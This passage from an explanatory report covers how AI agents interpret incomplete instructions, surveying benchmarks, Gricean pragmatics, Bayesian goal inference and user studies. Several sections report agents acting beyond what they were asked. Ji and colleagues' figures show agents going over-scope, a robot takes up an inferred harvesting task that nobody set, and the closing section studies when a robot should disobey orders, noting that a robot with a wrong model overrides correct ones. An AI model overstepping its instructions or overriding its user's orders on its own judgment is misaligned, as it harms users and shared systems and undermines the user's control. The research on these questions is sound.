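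A language model first splits each instruction into small pieces of information. It labels each piece as part of the goal, a constraint, an input (such as a file to use) or context. It then gives the piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how badly the task would suffer from a wrong value, and guessability measures how easily an agent could recover the right one. The researchers use these scores to decide which pieces are most worth removing:

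$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1-\text{guessability})$$

The name of a required output file might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which gives it a priority of 1. The name of an equally important input file might score 0.5 for guessability, because the agent could find it by listing the folder's contents, so its priority is 0.5. A detail that the agent is certain to guess has a priority of zero, however important it is.

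The researchers remove information in three ways. One original task is to format a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells, specified by a colour code, and horizontally centred values. If they delete the colour, the instruction is just to change the header's background colour. They can also replace the colour with the vaguer "a specific shade of blue" or the generic "an appropriate color".

The vague versions were the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in several attempts on 29.6% of the TheAgentCompany tasks with deleted details, 27.5% of the generic ones and 19.2% of the vague ones. This is surprising, because "a specific shade of blue" gives the agent more information than no colour. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents make confident assumptions about vague phrases but may notice when a detail is missing. Noticing would help only if the agent then looked for the detail or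 asked for it. The comparison used one model and variants of 13 original tasks, so the result may not hold for other models or tasks.

For the final benchmark of 285 instructions, the researchers deleted one or two details at a time. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Averaged over the models, success fell from 96% to 44% on MCP-Atlas, from 66% to 30% on TheAgentCompany and from 91% to 73% on SWE-Bench Pro. Letting agents question a simulated user recovered part of the loss. Deleting two details lowered success more than deleting one. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of tasks with one detail missing and 38.7% with two.

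People usually run an agent once per job, so counting a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeds makes the agents look more reliable than they would be in practice. The choice of omissions makes them look less reliable, because the researchers looked for details that were important and hard to guess, and fixed the proportion of damaging omissions in the final set. The averages therefore show how much such omissions can reduce success, but not how much a typical omission does.

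### When a gap does no harm

On one view, most gaps in an instruction are harmless, and a benchmark that creates gaps on purpose makes the problem look bigger than it is. Someone who asks a colleague to book a meeting room doesn't add that the room should have chairs, and spelling everything out would defeat much of the purpose of having an assistant.

In one of Pu and colleagues' examples, the original instruction is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version omits the calculation but still mentions both files and asks for a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", so there is little doubt about what the user wants.

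To find out which omissions matter, the researchers ran agents on each shortened instruction. They called an omission benign if the agents reliably reached the correct result, divergent if results varied and some attempts succeeded, and outcome-critical if every attempt failed. In the MCP-Atlas set, five models solved 90–100% of the tasks with benign omissions but only 8–14% of those with outcome-critical ones. A large gap was likely because the researchers had sorted the tasks by whether agents could do them, but it does confirm that some missing details hardly affect the result.

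Benign omissions are harder to count. Of 233 shortened instructions from TheAgentCompany, only 15 had benign omissions, while 54 were divergent and 146 outcome-critical. The other 18 had become different but valid tasks, as when a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. But the researchers had deliberately looked for important details to remove. Also, none of their reference models had completed 4 of the 13 original tasks even with the full instruction, so shortened versions of those tasks could look outcome-critical whichever detail was missing.

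Comparing kinds of detail is more useful. For each kind, the table shows the range of success rates across models when a detail of that kind was missing.

| Missing detail | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 35–48% | 57–64% |
| Constraint | 31–37% | 66–82% |
| Input | 35–49% | 78–91% |
| Context | 75–92% | 67–92% |

Missing context generally did the least harm, though each benchmark had only about a dozen such cases. This is probably because models already know a lot of jargon and common practice. Missing constraints did much more harm on MCP-Atlas. General knowledge can't supply the threshold or date range a user has in mind. Missing inputs mattered much less in code repair than in MCP-Atlas, perhaps because an agent can search the code and find the right file, whereas an external service may contain thousands of records that look equally suitable.

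UnderSpecBench similarly found that agents often recovered from vague intent when the target was clear, but not from a vague target when several objects fitted. A gap in an instruction is fairly safe if common knowledge or the agent's surroundings supply only one plausible answer. If they supply several, looking around may only make the agent more confident in a wrong guess.

A failed test doesn't always mean the user would be unhappy. An agent that picks a slightly different blue for the spreadsheet header fails the check for that colour code, but the user might not notice or care. Deleting the wrong data is more serious, as is any mistake that affects other people's work.

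Ji and colleagues found large differences of this kind between types of task. On most types, which involved a single bounded object such as a branch or a build file, agents were over-scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for tasks that controlled deployment and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring tasks. The last figure is uncertain because the paper lists seven task families of this type in one place but mentions only three in another. These tasks often involve settings that many services share, so misreading "the old alert" can silence a warning that the whole company relies on, whereas misreading "the old draft" may only mean restoring a document.

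## What instructions imply without stating

If someone asks "Could you close the door?", the listener usually just closes it. "Yes" would answer the literal question, but the speaker was making a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives this as an example of conversational implicature. People probably expect an assistant to make the same kind of inference. A developer who types "The tests are failing again" to a coding agent has only reported a fact, but almost certainly wants the agent to do something about it.

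When an instruction leaves a gap, comparing what the user said with what they could have said instead may offer a hint about how to fill it.

### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice was the first to analyse how listeners pick up these hints. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from what he calls the cooperative principle. People who talk to each other usually share some purpose, and each expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires. He divides this expectation into four groups of maxims:

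- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners assume the speaker is following Grice's maxims and look for a meaning that fits. In one of his examples, a stranded driver says they are out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver can infer it is probably open.

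The maxim of quantity explains why "delete some of the log files" implies that some should stay. The maxim of manner can explain why a user who types "make sure the test account can't log in" probably doesn't want the agent to delete the account. A user who wanted that could have typed the shorter "delete the test account".

Sometimes a speaker gives less information than the listener needs. Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend they hope to visit lives, and the other replies "Somewhere in the South of France", which implies that they don't know the town. By the same reasoning, a developer who types "Get rid of the old branch" either doesn't know the branch's name or thinks there is only one. An agent that finds three old branches can infer that the developer may be mistaken about the project, but not which branch they meant.

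Grice thought similar expectations apply when people help each other without speaking. In his example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A coding agent that acts beyond the scope of its instructions is like a helper who hands over six.

Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The passer-by could add "but I don't know whether it's open", and a user could type "delete some of the log files, or all of them if you need the space". An assistant therefore has to drop an inference when the user withdraws the grounds for it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) tests language models on both recognising and cancelling implicatures.

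What a speaker implies can also be indefinite. In Grice's example, a speaker says that a mutual friend who works in a bank likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker might mean that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice thinks that when several explanations would make a remark cooperative, the remark may imply nothing more definite than "one of these". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics object that the maxims are too loosely worked out to explain many cases. The maxims also don't include a way for an assistant to judge how confident to be in any one explanation.

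### Why people don't spell everything out

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that an efficient language will be ambiguous whenever the context helps to identify the meaning. They disagree with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who has cited ambiguity as a sign that language isn't well designed for communication. If they are right, users wouldn't necessarily do better to avoid hints and say exactly what they mean.

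Their argument uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty introduced earlier. If $M$ is the intended meaning and $C$ is the context, then an informative context means that

$$H(M \mid C) < H(M)$$

A speaker only has to supply the information that the context doesn't, which is $H(M \mid C)$ bits. Someone who reads the sentence without the context needs $H(M)$ bits, so the sentence looks ambiguous to them. Suppose a project has eight branches and two developers have just been discussing two of them. Picking one of eight branches takes three bits, but the listener is choosing between two and needs only one bit, which "the older one" supplies. The full name would repeat two bits that the listener already has.

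Piantadosi and colleagues add that short, common words are easy to say and understand, so it is efficient to reuse them for several meanings and let context distinguish them. Pilots instead say "Bravo" for the letter B because the longer word, though it takes more effort, is harder to mishear over a bad radio. Typing a branch's full name to an agent similarly takes more effort but is clearer.

The argument assumes that using context takes little effort, and that speaker and listener have similar expectations and are equally good at using context. These assumptions are less safe for a language-model agent than for a colleague, so wording that is efficient for the listener a user has in mind may not be efficient for the agent. An agent that starts a new session without a record of the discussion still has eight candidates, and "the older one" may not narrow them down to the right one. Conversely,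 an agent that has just read every file in a project may know things about it that the user has forgotten.

### Putting numbers on a hint

The rational speech act model turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. The speaker wants one of them and may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The speaker says "blue".

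The model begins with a literal listener, who considers only which objects the word describes. This listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each. The next step is a speaker who tends to choose words that would lead the literal listener to the right object:

$$S(w \mid o) \propto L_0(o \mid w)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L_0(o \mid w)$ is the probability that the literal listener assigns to object $o$ after hearing word $w$, and α is the speaker's rationality. The higher α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most informative word. With α at 1, the speaker chooses as follows.

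| Object the speaker wants | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Green square | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Someone who wants the blue circle will usually say "circle", since only one object is a circle. Someone who wants the blue square has no word that singles it out. Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the word to the object:

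$$L_1(o \mid w) \propto p(o)\,S(w \mid o)$$

If all three objects were equally likely at the start, the listener rescales the 0.50 and 0.33 in the "blue" column to sum to 1. The blue square then has a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

Like the joystick systems, this applies Bayes' rule over goals, but with a model of how the user speaks instead of how the user steers. The user model also has the same form. Since $L_0^{\alpha}$ equals $\exp(\alpha \ln L_0)$, the speaker is noisily optimal, with α as the sensitivity factor in place of β.

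In this example, the hint reduces uncertainty very little, from 1 bit for the literal listener to 0.97 bits for the pragmatic listener. When α is 4, the square's probability rises to 0.89 and the remaining uncertainty falls to 0.49 bits. When α is 0, the speaker picks any true word at random, so the choice of word gives no hint. Prior expectations can also outweigh the hint. If the circle had initially been three times as likely as the square, the square's probability after hearing "blue" would be only 0.33.

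The model does a little better on the log files. Suppose the user is equally likely to want all of them deleted or only some. A user who wants only some deleted has to say "some". With α at 1, a user who wants them all deleted says "some" a third of the time and "all" otherwise. After "some", the probability that the user wants only some deleted is therefore 0.75. Keeping some files is also safer, because an agent can delete more later but may not be able to restore them.

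### Inferring a goal from words and actions together

People often act while giving instructions. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, present CLIPS, an assistant that uses both a person's instructions and their actions as evidence of what they want. In the main test, a person and a robot move around a grid where locked doors block the way to some of four coloured gems. The person wants one gem, and the robot can help by fetching keys or unlocking doors. Each key opens doors of its own colour. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when three are available, and CLIPS infers which one they need from the gem they seem to be heading for.

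CLIPS assumes that the person has made a plan $\pi$ for both of them, mostly follows their own part of it, and sometimes states a short summary of it. To judge whether a sentence fits a plan, the system picks out a few important actions from the plan, and a language model estimates how likely someone would be to express them in those words. Bayes' rule then combines the evidence:

$$p(g,\pi \mid \text{words, actions}) \propto p(g,\pi)\prod_t p(u_t \mid s_t,\pi)\;p(a_t \mid s_t,\pi)$$

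where $u_t$ is what the person says at step $t$, $a_t$ is what they do and $s_t$ is the state of the grid. The robot's own movements don't count as evidence, because a robot that had stood still so far might conclude that the person's goal required no help. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals. As in hindsight optimisation, it never acts just to learn the goal.

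Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with several simpler methods on 30 of these puzzles. A hundred people also judged the puzzles, and each puzzle received 50 ratings. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen help that was correct, and recall is the share of the correct help that the method chose. For the literal method, the table shows the more accurate of two versions.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
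|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction following | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.26 | – |

The words-only method ignores the person's movements, but it isn't literal, because it considers why someone with each goal would ask for a red key. Modelling the speaker's purpose in this way raised precision from 0.65 to 0.90, and adding the movements raised it to 0.97. The movements helped more with identifying the goal, raising the probability assigned to the true gem from 0.55 to 0.74.

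GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, scored little better on the goal than the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four gems. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old. It also had only one attempt per puzzle and was given only the last frame of the animation that people saw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that it struggled with spatial reasoning and planning, so the score doesn't show how well it understood the language of the requests.

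CLIPS also performed best on a set of 25 problems from a simulated household, though the simpler methods ranked differently. In one problem, a person puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't give a number, but the plates imply three of each. Across the set, CLIPS provided all the help the person needed (recall 1.00), although some of its help was unnecessary (precision 0.87). Literal instruction following had a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.64, while the words-only method had much higher recall (0.96) but slightly lower precision (0.59).

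These conditions favored an assistant that models the speaker. The researchers wrote the problems, the list of goals was short and complete, and the simulated person who carried out the rest of each task cooperated much as people do in CLIPS's model. CLIPS also checks every possible goal and plan, which would be impractical with a goal set as large as a coding agent's. But its answers correlated closely with people's (0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the choice of help), so its assumptions about speakers can't be far from the ones people make in such puzzles.

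### Indirect requests in tests of language models

A language-model agent normally has no explicit model of the speaker, but it has learned from a great deal of text in which people hint and ask indirectly. How well it understands what people imply depends on the test. *DRInQ* (2026) varies the context of a remark and checks whether models recover what the speaker implied. Most of the twelve models scored around 60%, compared with 89% for people. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's models did better than GPT-4o, even though the researchers had used it to generate the data. The models the paper names date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

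People also agreed less about how to interpret indirect offers and requests, the part of the test closest to instructions, than other kinds of remark. Where people disagree about what a speaker wanted, a model's "wrong" answer may be reasonable.

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) distinguishes indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance or action, and remarks that express a feeling. Larger models came closer to people's interpretations. When a prompt drew the models' attention to implicature, their responses got higher ratings for relevance and quality. The paper also cites earlier findings that some leading models approach human performance on particular benchmarks, while smaller or open models often read remarks literally.

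*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) tests a prompt that explains Grice's maxims and tells the model to look for a hidden meaning when a remark seems to break one. The paper compares this prompt with a plain one and with one that asks the model to think step by step. As its title indicates, it reports a benefit. If a short summary of Grice helps, the models probably read some remarks literally because they didn't look for an implied meaning, not because they couldn't find one.

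Directing a model's attention to hidden meanings could also lead it to find some that aren't there. In an example from *DRInQ*, models read a speaker's confident manner as condescending, while people took into account that the speakers were siblings and read the remark as cooperative. A misreading like this only lowers the score on a test of interpretation, but an agent may act on it.

### What silence implies

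Users also convey something by what they don't mention. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice asking a household robot to go to a purple door. She doesn't mention the vase on the shortest path, so a robot whose only goal is to reach the door walks straight through it. Computer scientists have long called a version of this difficulty the frame problem, in which a description of what should change must also cover everything that should stay the same.

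When an instruction doesn't mention something, people usually take that to mean it should be left alone. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives a reason for this default: most ways of changing a house would make it worse. People have to ask for the rare improvements they want, but they seldom bother to say that a vase should be left intact.

The less detail people normally give in an instruction, the less an assistant can learn from what they leave out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent thinks a user is equally likely to want a file kept or deleted. Users who want it deleted mention it nine times in ten, and users who want it kept mention it one time in twenty. If the user doesn't mention the file, then by Bayes' rule the probability that they want it deleted falls from 0.5 to 0.10. But if the instruction is only "Tidy up before the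 release", even users who want the file deleted might mention it just one time in ten. In that case, the probability falls only to 0.49 when the user doesn't mention the file.

The surroundings can supply some of the missing evidence. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Nobody has to say that it should stay standing, because someone has obviously put a lot of work into it. Shah and colleagues developed an algorithm that reasons in this way. It considers different things that Alice might care about, represented by $\theta$, and calculates how likely each would be to produce the room as the robot finds it, $s_0$:

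$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

Alice is noisily optimal in this model. If she has been walking around the room and the vase is still whole, she probably cares about it, since someone who didn't care would more often have broken it. The robot adds the preferences it inferred to the task Alice set and walks around the vase.

A simpler robot that avoids all change would also spare the vase, but when the researchers added a toy train that moved around a track, this robot immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing. In another test, the train needed a new battery to keep running, and the same robot wouldn't supply one unless the task explicitly rewarded a running train. The inferring robot concluded that Alice wanted the train to run because it was running and one of two batteries was gone.

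The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

Much of what a coding agent finds in an old project is like the far-away vase. If developers work around a branch every day, it probably still exists because someone wants it, but a branch that nobody has opened for two years may be there because nobody noticed it. Its existence is weak evidence of whether anyone would miss it, so a cautious agent would leave it alone unless the user had asked for its removal.

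A robot can also rely too much on preferences it infers from its surroundings. In one test, a robot with no assigned task found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples and began to harvest them. The researchers hoped for this, but they warn that such a robot may carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set. The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been there. If it assumes that she picked two apples in 100 steps, it concludes that she can't have wanted them much. All of these tests took place in small grid worlds where the robot knew how everything worked and the researchers had listed the features that might matter.

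### Too literal, or too much

An assistant can misread an instruction by taking it too literally or by reading too much into it. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS fetches both, while the literal methods don't. The second key helps only if CLIPS has inferred the person's goal correctly. If the person had wanted one key for some other purpose, the second would have been unnecessary. A similar extra step on a company's systems could go beyond the scope of the task.

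More inference therefore helps when the assistant's model of the speaker is right, but can do harm when the model is wrong. In the example with the blue objects, the pragmatic listener favours the square because someone who wanted the circle would probably have said "circle". But suppose the speaker doesn't know that word. They have to say "blue" every time they want the circle, but still say it only half the time they want the square. So when they say "blue", the correct probabilities are 0.33 for the square and 0.67 for the circle. A listener who assumes that the speaker knows all four words will still favour the square, and would have done better to read "blue" literally.

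Software users often don't know all the options a program offers. Someone may ask an agent to delete old notifications because they don't know that the program can archive them. An agent that assumes the user knows about both options will infer that they considered archiving and rejected it. That inference would be sensible for an experienced user.

Speakers also make assumptions about the listener. For Grice, something is an implicature only if the speaker thinks the listener can work it out. The people who wrote instructions for HERB gave more detail once they learned how limited its planner was. A user who thinks an agent is a simple program may spell everything out and mean no more than they say, while one who thinks of it as a colleague may rely on hints. The same sentence could come from either user, so the agent has to decide how much unstated meaning to infer.

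An agent can allow for this by considering more than one kind of speaker. If the listener in the blue example thinks the speaker is equally likely to know or not know the word "circle", it assigns the square a probability of 0.43, fairly close to the literal listener's 0.5. The two possible inferences largely cancel out, so an assistant that knows little about its user can't learn much from the user's choice of words.

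## When the instruction differs from what the user wants

The user with the failing checkout, who typed "Add a retry module to pay again", didn't know that most of the timed-out payments had gone through. More careful wording wouldn't have helped, because the user couldn't mention a fact they didn't know.

Users get into this position in several ways. They may not know a requirement exists. Someone who wants a nightly check of their servers' settings may never have considered what should happen to old warnings when a colleague deletes the list of approved settings. They may be wrong about a cause, like the checkout user, who thinks a timeout means the payment failed. Or they may not have decided what they want. A person who asks for an essay with "a unique tone" may have no tone in mind until they read a draft and dislike it.

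Research on shared autonomy mostly assumes that these problems don't arise, because the user usually knows which cup they want. The joystick user can also see the arm heading for the wrong cup, while the checkout user may not learn about the double charges until customers complain.

### Testing agents on half-understood jobs

Liu and colleagues, who came up with the checkout example, built a benchmark called TiGanEval to test how agents handle such users. It has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, such as running a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements, which the researchers fixed in advance and a program can check. If $r_i(x)$ is 1 when the finished work $x$ meets requirement $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the outcome is

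$$U(x)=r_1(x)\,r_2(x)\,r_3(x)\,r_4(x)\,r_5(x)$$

A single unmet requirement makes the product zero, and Liu and colleagues count only an outcome of 1 as a success. They also score the work by the share of the five requirements it meets, so a module that meets four fails with a score of 80%.

Claude Opus 5 created the tasks by reworking complete specifications. It invented a project owner who knew only some of the requirements and might be wrong about causes. It then removed anything in the project files that stated the missing requirements outright, but left evidence of them in the code, the records of past runs or the results of experiments the agent could run. Human reviewers checked that the evidence in each task pointed to a single correct behaviour.

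Each agent worked under three conditions:

- Full information: the first instruction states all five requirements.
- Partial: the first instruction states only what the owner knows. As in the full-information condition, a general prompt tells the agent to treat the owner's messages as evidence and investigate the project.
- Literal: the first instruction is the partial one, but the general prompt tells the agent to treat it as the complete specification and infer nothing more.

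In the partial and literal conditions, the agent could submit its work up to four times. Another language model played the owner. After a failed submission, the owner learned of one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and wrote a new message about it. In the partial condition, the agent could also ask the owner questions, but the owner often had to answer "I do not know".

The table shows the success rates of the eight models that Liu and colleagues call frontier models.

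| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, up to four submissions | Full information, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
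| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

Every model's success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the partial instruction replaced the full one. The project, the tools and the general prompt stayed the same, so the models could usually do the work but didn't find out what it involved.

Treating the instruction as evidence helped. At the first submission, scores were 16 to 34 points higher in the partial condition than in the literal one, but success rates rose by only 2 to 19 points, because an agent that discovers two more requirements still fails if it misses a third. The literal prompt is stricter than most real ones because the agent must leave unrelated defects alone, even where a repair would improve the project. The comparison therefore measures the gain over no inference at all, and a typical agent would probably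 gain less from a change of prompt.

Even after four submissions, the models' success rates were 16 to 47 points lower than with full information and one submission. Kimi K3 came close to its full-information rate on the software tasks (82.5% against 90.0%) but not on the research tasks (20.8% against 50.0%). When software breaks an unstated requirement, the agent can often see the problem by running the program. A research requirement may concern which controls an experiment needs, and ignoring it doesn't cause a crash.

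### From a complaint to the rule behind it

Someone who doesn't know a requirement can only describe what happened when something goes wrong. In one task, the owner reports that a program didn't release the network connection after it finished with a response, which could eventually leave no connections free. The full requirement is that the program must close each response exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops halfway, and must never read from it afterwards. An agent can fix the reported case and leave the others broken.

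After a complaint, the frontier models met the requirement behind it by their next submission in 37–59% of cases. They met at most 18% of the other missing requirements before a complaint pointed to them. Two submissions after a complaint, 40% of the requirements behind the complaints were still unmet, though the same models met 84% of these when given full information.

In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a nightly check of server settings, models responded very differently to the owner's complaints. GPT-5.6 Luna met one of the five requirements in its first submission, three in its second, four in its third and all five in its fourth. When the owner complained about duplicate warnings, Luna adopted the project's own way of tracking them, which also met a requirement the owner never mentioned. GPT-5.6 Sol met two requirements each time. It removed the symptom described in the first complaint,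 received a second complaint about the same underlying problem, and then submitted unchanged work twice. In the literal condition, Luna failed even the requirement the owner had stated, because part of the rule was in the project's code.

The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts from the partial condition, including some by four small open models, and assigned each a main cause. In 24 of them the agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call over and over. In 72 it mishandled the evidence:

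- In 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.
- In 21, its own test run displayed the problem and it changed nothing.
- In 11, it repaired only the case in the complaint.
- In 10, it acted on the owner's false belief although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the test that would have exposed the problem.

In the other 4, a repair broke something that had worked. It was therefore fairly rare for agents to fail by deferring too much to the owner. More often, they went beyond the instruction and inferred the wrong thing. Making them write a plan first didn't help. Of the three models that tried it, two succeeded less often and one did no better.

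The size of the drop depends on how much the first instruction leaves out. It covered none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. Real users may know more about their own jobs. But every missing requirement in TiGanEval was discoverable, which no real project guarantees, and the simulated owner noticed a problem after every failed submission, while a real owner might notice nothing for months.

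### Evidence from real coding sessions

Liu and colleagues looked for such gaps in 100 randomly chosen sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real people's work with coding agents. The average session had 17 user messages. In 56% of sessions, the first instruction left out at least one requirement that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them.

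The paper's abstract describes these requirements as inferable from the project. But the annotators counted everything in the session up to that point, including errors and results that the agent's own work had produced. An agent that studied the project carefully at the start would probably have found fewer of them. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, and a requirement tends to look obvious in hindsight. The agent had to wait for the user to bring up the other 48%.

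The 56% also includes people who knew about a requirement and saved it for later. A developer might ask for a login page and plan to discuss the error messages once the page exists. The figure therefore mixes ordinary omissions with the kind of ignorance that TiGanEval simulates, and the analysis doesn't show how common each is.

### Wishes that are still forming

The agent in the checkout example can find the answer in the logs, but the user who asks for an essay with a unique tone may not yet have a specific tone in mind. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) follows such a user through several drafts. The assistant asks what kind of unique tone the user wants, and the user isn't sure. The user finds a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant. After reading both, the user realises that they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

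Kim and colleagues model this with a growing set of wishes. Let $I_t$ be the wishes the user has formed by turn $t$, and $R(I_t)$ the more specific ones that they haven't formed but would recognise. Then

$$I_{t+1}=I_t\cup\{w\in R(I_t):\text{the assistant's response brings up } w\}$$

Suppose a user asks for a poem about an animal. They would like one about a cat but haven't thought of cats, so they can't usefully answer the question "What kind of animal?" A draft about a dog might make them realise they want the poem to be about a pet, and another draft or a direct suggestion might then lead them to the cat.

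Kim and colleagues trained two small models to offer options while a simulated user's wishes were vague and to refine one option once they became specific. On a scaled measure of how many wishes the simulated users discovered in creative writing, Qwen3-8B scored 45.2% after training, compared with 39.0% when only prompted to help users explore. A similar prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a drawing task from 45.6% to 40.0%, because the model mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. That result is partly due to the study's design, since Kim and colleagues made their simulated users unable to answer such questions.

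Seventy-five people also wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. With roughly 25 people per group, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. The conversations do support the modelling assumption that users' wishes mostly become more specific and seldom reverse. Only four of the 75 contained a genuine change of mind.

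Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested fourteen larger models with simulated users who started out vague. One user says "I need something to keep him busy" when the task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns before it commits to a task, and the researchers check which of 15 candidates it considers most likely. On average, the models chose the right one 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for office work and 32% for command-line tasks, compared with 7% for random guessing. The GPT-5.4 models usually committed after one or two turns. Longer conversations didn't always help, as Qwen3.5-9B talked for six to eight turns and was right only 16–25% of the time.

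Fifty people who took the assistant's role in shopping chose the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. The users in this comparison began with much more concrete requests, so the 48% isn't comparable with the 22% above. The test also used only five products, and people's lead over the best model is small enough to be due to chance. When the models read the people's conversations, their median score rose to 49.5%. People's advantage therefore seems to have come from how they talked to the user, since the median model chose about as well as they did from the same conversations.

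In Dai and colleagues' benchmark, however, the user has a fixed task from the start but can't express it at first. A parent who only wanted to keep a child busy might be happy with several of the 15 toys, but the benchmark accepts only one. The researchers compared their simulated users with real people who described tasks they had already completed, and they acknowledge that this comparison can't validate the vaguest simulated requests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) instead lets the user's hidden intent change from turn to turn, though it scores only the final answer.

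If the user's wishes depend on what the assistant shows them, the assistant can also influence what they end up wanting. Kim and colleagues limit this influence in their model by assuming that an assistant can bring out only wishes the user was already disposed to have. Real users may be easier to steer. For example, someone who sees three options for an essay may settle on the best of them and never think of a fourth.

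### When disobedience serves the user

If an instruction can be wrong, an assistant might do better to act on what it thinks the user wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, work out when this is true. In their model, a person gives a robot an order $o$ at each step and the robot chooses an action $a$. The value of an action is

$$R(a)=\theta\cdot\phi(a)$$

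where $\phi(a)$ lists the action's features, such as its speed and cost, and $\theta$ represents how much the person cares about each. The person knows $\theta$ and is noisily optimal, so their orders are usually good but sometimes mistaken. The robot has to infer $\theta$ from the orders. Milli and colleagues measure what the person gains from the robot's independence as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[R(a)-R(o)]$$

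$\Delta$ is zero for a robot that always obeys. It is never negative for a robot that has a correct model of the person and takes the action with the highest expected value, because obeying is always one of the robot's options and it departs from an order only when it expects something better. Such a robot always obeys a person who never makes mistakes. When the person does make mistakes, the robot gains on average, but only because it sometimes disobeys.

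The earlier mug and bowl example illustrates this if each push counts as an order. After three pushes to the left and one to the right, the probability that the user wants the mug on the left is 0.88. Obeying the last push has an expected value of −0.88, compared with −0.12 for moving left, so disobeying gains 0.76 on average.

The result reverses if the robot's model is wrong. Suppose the user wants a spoon on the right that isn't on the robot's list, and made the first three pushes only to get around a vase. The robot still calculates 0.88 for the mug and disobeys a correct order. Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten possible actions. Robots whose models lacked features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still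 did better than one that always obeyed.

An assistant is therefore safer considering too many possible reasons for an order than too few. A coding agent that considers speed and tidiness, but not whether other teams use a file, will see an instruction to keep a messy duplicate as a mistake.

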